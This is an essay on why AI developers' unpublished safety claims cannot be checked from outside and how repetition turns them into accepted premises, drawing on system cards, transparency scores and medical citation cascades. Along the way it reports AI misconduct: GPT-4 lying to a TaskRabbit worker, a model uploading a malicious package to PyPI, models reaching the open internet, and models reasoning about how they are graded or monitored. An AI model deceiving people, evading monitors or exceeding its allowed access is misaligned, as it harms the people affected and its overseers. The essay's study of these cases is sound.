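# How unpublished safety claims by AI companies become accepted assumptions

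## What an unpublished safety claim is and where it appears

Developers are the companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers regularly make public statements about how they trained their models, how safe those models are and how much those models speed up research. Such a statement is an unpublished claim if outsiders cannot inspect the evidence for it. Other people repeat these claims, and eventually arguments, forecasts and policies depend on them.

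A typical example concerns the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Safety researchers read this text for signs of planned misbehavior, so they care whether training has taught the model to leave those signs out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model Claude Opus 4.5 states in one sentence that the model's reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, included no rewards or penalties based on the content of its reasoning text.

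A reader can check that Anthropic added the sentence on 5 December 2025, after the card first came out in November, and logged the change. A reader can also see the qualification that follows it, that earlier stages of training used some reasoning text from prior models. But a reader cannot verify the claim itself, because Anthropic published it without the scoring code, the instructions to the graders or the records of the training runs. Talking to the finished model cannot establish what was rewarded during training months earlier.

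### How developers train and test a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of text. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. Post-training then turns the pretrained network into an assistant.

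Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another language model, gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This repeats over a huge number of attempts, or episodes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is how models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The Opus 4.5 sentence matters because, if the grader sees the chain of thought as well as the answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly.

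An evaluation is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Developers run evaluations on the model they release and on snapshots, which are copies saved during training. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.5, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. An outsider who repeats one of these evaluations on the public model may therefore get a lower score even if nobody made a mistake.

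An evaluation produces transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one model run: the prompt, the chain of thought, any tool calls (commands the model sends to other software) and the output. Developers hold far more transcripts than anyone outside the companies. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million of them for cases where a model had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

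### Where the claims appear

A developer releases a system card with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Review before release is mostly internal. For Claude Opus 4.5, one Anthropic team wrote up the dangerous capabilities, another criticised the write-up, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and consulted outside experts, while third-party evaluators ran a few. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. METR, a research non-profit, is a prominent example.

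Companies sometimes publish a model's system card late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The article quotes Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who complains that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

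A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how dangerous its current models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires Anthropic to write these reports but lets it withhold sensitive details, such as training methods, so the public often gets a less detailed version than staff do. The policy also aims for independent outsiders to review the reports. Anthropic (2025) piloted this with a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, and published METR's review alongside one by an internal team. Outside reviews can also be redacted, meaning that material is removed from the evaluator's report at the developer's request.

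Review of this kind can challenge a company's safety claims, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic shared extra non-public material with METR, whose *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

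Developers choose what review their blog posts go through. For example, OpenAI staff showed Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, a draft post about graders that had accidentally read chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI then edited the post to answer the reviewer's most important questions. OpenAI still left out the scale of the reinforcement learning because that information is commercially sensitive, although the reviewer considered it the most important unstated fact.

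Staff posts on social media, interviews and private remarks usually get no outside review and have no changelog. Some reach the public secondhand. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* relays a report that people at OpenAI had put a lot of effort into keeping the chain of thought out of grading. That may well have been true, but OpenAI later disclosed that graders had read the chain of thought during part of the training of some recent models.

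### Five steps of evidence

Published support for a claim ranges from nothing to everything an outsider needs to get the same result. Five steps cover the range.

1. *Bare assertion.* The developer states the claim and offers no evidence. The Opus 4.5 sentence about rewards and reasoning text belongs here.

2. *Summary figure.* The developer gives a number without enough detail to interpret it. After security incidents in 2026, Anthropic told lawmakers that it had reviewed 141,006 runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US House of Representatives asked which period, models and types of evaluation the number covered, and whether the three known incidents were the only ones.

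3. *Figure with method.* The developer explains how it got the number. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.5 hid information in its chain of thought, for instance in the choice between bulleted and numbered lists. It took 11,000 maths transcripts and had an older model paraphrase the reasoning, which would erase most such codes. It then trained one copy of the Opus 4.5 base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two scored almost the same on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so hidden codes were probably not doing much of the work. A reader can find the weak spots (only maths, no tool use, a snapshot from before the final model) but cannot rerun the test without the transcripts and the base model.

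4. *Data or transcripts.* The developer publishes some of the raw material. In September 2026 OpenAI added chain-of-thought examples to the GPT-6 Astra card to illustrate "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and not only about the task. Readers can now decide whether they would apply the label to those examples. They cannot tell from them how common the behaviour is, since OpenAI picked them.

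5. *Result that others can reproduce.* The developer releases what an outsider needs to repeat the work. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets behind OpenAI's tests of how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a chain of thought, together with code for computing the score. Even this was a subset, and it covers the test, not the training of the models that took it.

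The scale applies to single claims rather than whole documents, because claims in the same document can sit at different levels. The bare assertion and the paraphrase test above, for example, come from the same short section of one system card. Evidence transparency means publishing the evidence behind a conclusion so that readers can form their own view. It doesn't really begin until a company publishes data or transcripts. If the company publishes only a figure and its method, readers can judge the test's design but must take the result on trust.

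### Claims about training, behaviour, capability and risk

How much outsiders can do without the developer's help depends on what the claim is about.

Claims about what a model can do are the easiest to check. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark, and published code helps to explain a disputed score. In 2024, Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* examined several release announcements. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using a prompt that makes the model reason step by step. With the method OpenAI used for rival models, it scored 87.2%. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 scores from a year earlier. Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores, and Chan read their source code and found that these came from the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude on more than half of the shared benchmarks.

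Some evidence about model capabilities still stays private. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish the results, which is hard to object to.

Outsiders can partly test claims about how a model tends to behave. Anthropic set up a scenario that might lead a model to sabotage software it had to write. Claude Opus 4.5 never did so, and Claude Opus 4.1 did in 0.8% of runs. An outsider could build a similar test but would need many runs to see any sabotage at a rate that low. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This result is harder to repeat because the simulation used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

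Claims about a particular incident depend on the transcript. Anthropic described how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the environment contained clear evidence that it was not. Only someone who can read the full transcript can assess whether the model was confused or reckless.

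Most claims about training cannot be checked by testing the released model, because different training histories can produce much the same behaviour. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it had trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. On 24 November 2025 it corrected the card to say that the training data had mixed the public training and test sets. It also replaced the chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set, on which the model had not trained. Readers could not have found the error from the original scores.

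A risk claim is a judgement about how likely serious harm is, and it draws on claims of the other kinds. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". No experiment produces such a rating. Outsiders can examine the argument for it, but they may lack a fact that the argument depends on. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons help did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report during that period.

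All of this assumes that the public can use the model. "Model 2" in the Axios headline is an internal system that Anthropic has no plans to release and that is apparently stronger than anything it sells. Outsiders cannot test even a capability claim about a model like that.

### From statement to correction

An unpublished claim may be true. Chan, a harsh critic of press releases, found that specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct and that the misleading claims are in the headlines. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the accidental grading, but added that the post would not convince anyone who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade.

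Safety claims are hard to judge because the company making them knows much more about whether they are true than outsiders do. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, recall that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and expect AI developers to face similar incentives. Those incentives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show which claims are false, and developers sometimes disclose bad news that nobody else could have found. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward.

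A claim can pass through four stages: statement, repetition, outside review and correction. The developer first states the claim. Journalists, researchers and officials then repeat it, sometimes without its qualifications. If each of them follows earlier opinions and ignores their own evidence, the result is an information cascade. In outside review, someone independent examines the support for the claim, and in correction, the developer amends or withdraws it. The order varies. OpenAI, for example, sought review of its grading post before publishing it. A claim may also never get past repetition.

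## Why outsiders cannot check what a developer says

Outsiders mostly know only what a developer chose to publish about how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what the results were. Economists call this kind of gap information asymmetry. The textbook case is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. In Milgrom's summary of it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), owners of good cars keep them if the going price is too low, which leaves the worse cars for sale. Careful AI developers have a similar problem, because a company that tested its model thoroughly but cannot prove it looks much the same from outside as one that did not test thoroughly.

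### What only the developer holds

Four kinds of evidence usually stay inside the company, and each puts different claims out of reach.

- *Unreleased models.* Outsiders cannot check what an internal model can do, how it behaves or how much it speeds up the developer's research. Nor can they rerun tests that the developer ran on snapshots.
- *Training data and reward signals.* Without these, nobody outside can confirm what the developer rewarded or which texts the model learned from. This also affects benchmark scores, because a model may have seen the test questions during training. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.
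- *Raw chains of thought.* Many products show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, or nothing. Claims about why a model did something, or how often it suspects a test, then depend on the developer's reading of text that others cannot see.
- *Failed or unreported tests.* A developer may run a test several times, on several versions of a model, and publish some of the results. A claim such as "we found no sign of sabotage" is hard to judge if readers don't know how hard the developer looked or what it left out.

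Third-party evaluators sometimes see part of this material. They may not be able to pass it on, as the redactions in METR's reports show.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard of how much companies make public. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as usage, monitoring and incident reporting. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, and companies could contest the results.

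The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The best-known developers were in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35.

Growing secrecy does not explain the whole 17-point fall. The researchers made the test harder, keeping only nine indicators exactly the same, and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Fewer companies also cooperated. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to write six of the 13 reports themselves from public sources, including Anthropic's, and those six scored around half as much as the reports that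 companies wrote.

Still, some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025).

The results on testing matter most for safety claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that others could reproduce. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four, but each got at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. The Index awards points for disclosing information, so a score doesn't show whether the information is true.

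The chief executives have since promised more transparency. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wants the company "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie suggests they start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, which they already know. Among the companies in the 2025 Index, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, had published this. Meanwhile, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies share information out of public view.

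### One good result, out of how many?

A developer can mislead readers without publishing anything false, simply by choosing which results to publish. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters.

Suppose a test gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if a model is safe and 30% of the time if it is not. A reader starts at even odds. Out of 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, 90 safe models and 30 unsafe ones would get the reassuring result. So if the developer runs the test once and reports a reassuring result, the probability that the model is safe rises to 90 out of 120:

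0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose the developer runs four independent tests and reports a reassuring result if it gets any. A safe model fails to reassure on all four with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so the developer almost always has good news to report. But an unsafe model fails all four with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.2401. That leaves a 75.99% chance of good news about an unsafe model. The reader should now conclude:

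0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.7599) = 57%

The published sentence could be the same in both cases. With ten tests instead of four, that sentence would raise the reader's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

Running more tests is a good thing if the developer publishes all of them:

| What the developer ran and published | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Probability that the model is safe |
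|---|---|---|---|
| One test, which was reassuring | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Four tests, but only a reassuring one published | 0.9999 | 0.7599 | 57% |
| Four tests, all published, all reassuring | 0.6561 | 0.0081 | 99% |
| Four tests, all published, exactly one reassuring | 0.0036 | 0.4116 | under 1% |

A reader who sees only one good result cannot tell which row applies. If the reader thinks it equally likely that the developer ran one test or picked from four, the answer is about 64%.

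Real tests are rarely independent. Four similar tests of one model tend to give the same result, so picking among them is less misleading than the calculation suggests. But a team can produce much the same bias without bad intentions if it reruns a test whenever the result looks alarming, thinking something probably broke, and never reruns one with a reassuring result.

Developers also choose how to analyse a result. Chan describes an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack. OpenAI split the task into five parts, such as obtaining materials and preparing the agent for release. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five parts, and students with GPT-4 did better on three. OpenAI treated the parts as five separate hypotheses, applied a statistical correction that made each one much harder to confirm, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that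 the parts belong to one task and that adding them together gives a significant effect for experts. Chan could make this argument because the results for each part were available.

Readers often most need to know how many tests a developer ran. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which developers state whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and how they deal with the "file-drawer" risk that results stay unpublished. It also suggests publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of a private test plan. The developer can later reveal the plan and prove that it did not change the plan after seeing the results.

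### When silence is bad news

If developers can hide bad results, perhaps readers should assume that any missing result is bad. Two economists showed in 1981 that this assumption works very well under some conditions.

Milgrom imagined a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same conclusion for a seller who sets the price.

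Private safety scores can become known through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If all of them stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and everyone can work out its score.

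Unravelling often fails in practice, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises two reasons from the later literature. One is that disclosure can be costly. Suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 25 points because it reveals trade secrets or takes up staff time. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish. The developer with 50 would be left with 25 if it published, but gets 30 by staying silent alongside the two below it. So three developers stay silent, and outsiders give them all the same rating. If publishing cost only 5 points, every developer except the worst would still publish. This fits the finding in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that costs prevent full disclosure only if they are large enough to outweigh its benefits.

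The other reason is that outsiders may not know whether the evidence exists. If there are also five developers that have run no test, outsiders' best guess for each is 50. They cannot tell these five apart from the developers that scored 30 and 10 and stayed silent. The seven silent developers average about 41, so the worst one gets a rating four times its true score and has no reason to speak up. The situation with AI is similar. Transformer notes that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without safety results, it was unclear for weeks whether the company had done any safety testing.

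Milgrom's condition that the salesman cannot misreport is also a problem here, because outsiders cannot test a claim about training the way a buyer can test-drive a car. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer cannot detect withholding, so the salesman reports the most favourable data and leaves out the rest, which is the selective reporting in the calculation above.

People also don't seem to be naturally suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

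Readers should judge a developer's silence case by case. Silence is suspicious when the developer clearly has the information and could easily release it. Anthropic, for example, must know which period and which models its count of 141,006 reviewed runs covers. If the company refused to answer Rep. Casar's question about this, readers could fairly hold the refusal against it. Silence about an experiment that may never have happened gives much less reason for suspicion.

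### Published results that do not explain the conclusion

Outsiders cannot check a developer's conclusion from published results if the developer doesn't explain how the results support it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that this explanation was usually missing, especially for biological and cyber threats.

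In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. It published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. These scores do little to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 was still below the threshold, or which scores would have changed its mind.

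Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in this area. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4's ability to attack simulated computer networks as a key indicator of catastrophic cyber risk. It ruled out dangerous capabilities, but for one set of three networks it reported only that the model generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already beaten two of them.

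Stein-Perlman's other complaint is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. If testers withhold a useful tool or allow only one attempt, the model looks weaker than it is. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, but the score rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts. Other researchers redid some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set performance rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities turned out to be right, but its tests were bad evidence for it.

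One reader of the post replied that high thresholds are defensible because current tests provide little evidence of how useful a model is in real life. That may be true, but the companies would have to make that argument themselves. Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which would take fairly little effort.

In later reports, companies changed their argument. By August 2025 Stein-Perlman was writing that AI companies had "started saying safeguards are load-bearing", meaning that they now relied on filters and other protections to argue that a model was safe, where they had previously argued that it was too weak to be dangerous. The new argument is more honest about high test scores, but outsiders need evidence that the safeguards work. In the 2025 Index, only three of the 13 companies had published evaluations of how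 effective their safeguards were, and none of those evaluations were reproducible. An outsider also could not have learned from the public model that Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for contractors.

Developers have also begun to write out their reasoning at more length. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, set out an argument that METR could examine and dispute.

### Looking safe and looking powerful

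Developers have commercial and legal reasons to slant what they disclose. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while reports of risks could expose a company to lawsuits. This may explain why far more companies publish capability results than risk reports. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which a company discloses information or meets formal metrics that do little for safety.

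A developer may also have reason to publicize danger, because a warning can make it look powerful. If a company announces that its model could soon help novices build weapons, regulators may worry, but investors may conclude that the model is very capable. The same goes for claims that a model greatly speeds up research. Developers have the most reason to play down failures of their own safeguards and training, because those failures make them look both unsafe and incompetent.

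The best argument for giving extra trust to admissions against interest is that a developer has little reason to invent them. American rules of evidence use a similar idea, allowing some second-hand statements if they were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. Anthropic, for example, had little to gain from inventing its admission that it accidentally trained on chains of thought. A reassuring statement is weaker evidence, because a developer would probably want to make it whether or not it was true.

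A company's admission of a fault is only limited evidence of its honesty, because it may expect a leak or want to make its other claims more believable. It can also understate the fault. Readers had good reason to believe that the error Anthropic disclosed for Claude Mythos Preview happened. They had less reason to be sure that it affected only about 8% of chains of thought, because only Anthropic can search the records behind that figure. An admission about one part of training also doesn't make a reassuring claim about another part true.

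### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to withhold evidence. A full transcript of a bioweapons test might contain usable instructions. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. Rivals can copy a published training method or train their own models on published chains of thought.

Companies gave several such reasons to Wan and colleagues. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by saying the information was proprietary. Google said that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data by planting harmful material in it. It also said that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and "bad actors" reconstruct its approach. Wan and colleagues add that disclosing training data is unattractive while copyright lawsuits are under way, a reason companies are less likely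 to give publicly.

These reasons are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM's models are not at the frontier and it sells mainly to other businesses, which have more use for such details. Security does not always prevent disclosure either. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security.

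Developers have the strongest case for secrecy when they withhold hazardous transcripts and the details of training, including the reward signals that outsiders would need to check many claims. They have a much weaker case for withholding how many tests they ran, which results they left out and what score would have changed their minds. Those facts would do little to help someone build a weapon, and a competitor would learn far less from them than from the training code.

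## How repetition turns a claim into a premise

People who cannot check a claim often go by whether others believe it. This works if some of those people have checked it. If none have, belief in the claim can spread without any new evidence, until writers use it as a premise without arguing for it. The best measurements of this process come from medicine, where researchers can trace a claim through decades of citations.

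### A muscle disease and a five-sentence letter

Many specialists came to believe that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, β amyloid builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. This protein is also known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) investigated where that belief came from. Greenberg collected every English-language paper in PubMed, a database of medical research, that addressed the claim, and recorded which papers each one cited in support. The resulting map had 242 papers and 675 citations.

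Ten of the papers mattered most because they contained original data on the question. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. They found five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

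The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the 214 citations to this data. Nobody published a rebuttal of the contrary results; later authors left them out, which Greenberg calls citation bias. Even the laboratory behind the supportive papers did this. It had also produced two of the contrary papers, and it left one of them out of all its later papers while citing other data papers on β amyloid 104 times.

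The claim spread mostly through review articles. A citation path is a chain of papers, each citing the next. By 2007 the map contained 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 against it. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths, and none of the four contained new data on the claim. Greenberg calls this process amplification, in which authors cite papers that contain no evidence and each citation makes the claim look better supported.

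Some citations changed the meaning of the original work. One team found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" in the other two, but three later papers cited this result as confirmation. Another paper hypothesised that the deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the claim, stated as fact, that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine of which led to papers that did not address timing.

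Greenberg also ran a simulation in which every author who supported the claim acknowledged the contrary papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the most authoritative in the field, by the kind of calculation search engines use to rank web pages. So citation bias alone was enough to make the belief look settled. Greenberg studied why people accepted the belief and did no experiments on muscle, so the simulation doesn't show that the belief was false. Scientists were already using it as a premise. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals that discussed the claim, and eight of them contained citation bias or invented support, in some cases to justify the proposed research.

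The second case is simpler and had much higher stakes. In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

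Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of this letter. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each article used the letter. They found that 439 articles (72%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

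Dropping a condition like this is probably the easiest way to distort a claim. Porter and Jick had studied hospital patients, but doctors were deciding whether to prescribe opioids for chronic pain, on which the letter had no data. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. Their count of citations cannot show how many doctors prescribed differently because of the letter. The claim also had a company promoting it. In 2007 the manufacturer of the opioid OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges that they had misled doctors, patients and regulators about the risk of addiction.

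A related idea spread with even less evidence. "Pseudoaddiction", a term from 1989, is the idea that patients who seem addicted to opioids may be seeking relief from undertreated pain. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) found 224 articles that discussed the concept by 2014. Only 18 added to or questioned it, all with anecdotes or theory, and none tested it empirically.

### Why sensible people follow the crowd

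None of this requires dishonest or lazy authors. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people can all settle on a wrong answer, even when their combined evidence is enough to get it right.

In the model, people decide one after another whether to accept something that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Suppose each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each person can also see what everyone before them decided, but not the evidence they had. Anyone who finds the two sides evenly balanced tosses a coin.

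The first person can only follow their own evidence. The second person follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's decision, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two make the same decision, the third person should copy it even if their own evidence points the other way, because the two decisions together outweigh that evidence. But then the fourth person learns nothing new from the third decision, so they should copy as well, and so should everybody after that. This is an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

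Suppose the claim is true. The first two people both accept it if both have good evidence, or if the first has good evidence, the second has misleading evidence and the coin favours the first:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595

They both reject it if both have misleading evidence, or if only the first does and the coin again favours the first:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195

In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two people face the same odds. So the share of cascades that end up wrong is:

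0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25%

A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, and a crowd of thousands does barely better. If just 25 people shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The crowd does so badly because people see each other's conclusions but not each other's evidence. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, contrary evidence accumulates and eventually overturns a mistake when everyone's evidence is visible, but a cascade never reverses by itself when people see only decisions. By the same logic, a hundred experts who endorse a safety claim without giving their reasons may provide little more evidence than the first two.

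In theory, a cascade is also fragile, because it rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can break it. Greenberg thinks the β amyloid belief may have been a cascade, but doubts that medical beliefs collapse so easily. Many authors may never have heard of the contrary data, because no review article mentioned it. Researchers who had won grants to study the claim also had reasons to keep believing it.

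### One source, counted three times

In the model, everybody starts with some evidence of their own. But for an unpublished claim about training, most people outside the company have only the developer's statement, and repeating it adds no evidence.

Readers can easily miss this. Suppose a developer states that it never trained on some kind of data, and a reader thinks the developer is three times as likely to make this statement if it is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, the reader should now believe it at 3 to 1, or 75%. Then the reader comes across two posts by two different people, both repeating the claim. If the reader treats each post as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds become:

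3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1

That is 96%. But if both authors relied only on the developer's statement, they would have written the same posts whether or not it was true, so the odds should still be 3 to 1, or 75%.

The answer changes if one of the authors has seen the training records. That author's claim might warrant its own factor of three, which would bring the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. How each author knows therefore matters a great deal, and many don't explain it in their posts. Likewise, when several forecasts rest on one evaluator's estimate, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

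### The TaskRabbit worker

In a well-known story from 2023, GPT-4 hired a human and lied to them. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the episode is unusually easy to trace because the evaluator later published a log.

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives an example from these tests in five bullet points. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and asks them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks whether they are talking to a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", reasons that it should hide that it is a robot and make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment,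 and the worker then provides the results.

Right after the example, OpenAI wrote that the versions ARC tested were "ineffective at the autonomous replication task". ARC had not tested the final version.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the longer account, noting that the excerpt "received more attention than we anticipated". The idea of hiring someone came from the prompt, which told GPT-4 to "hire a human to make a 2Captcha account", 2Captcha being a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the pages in text.

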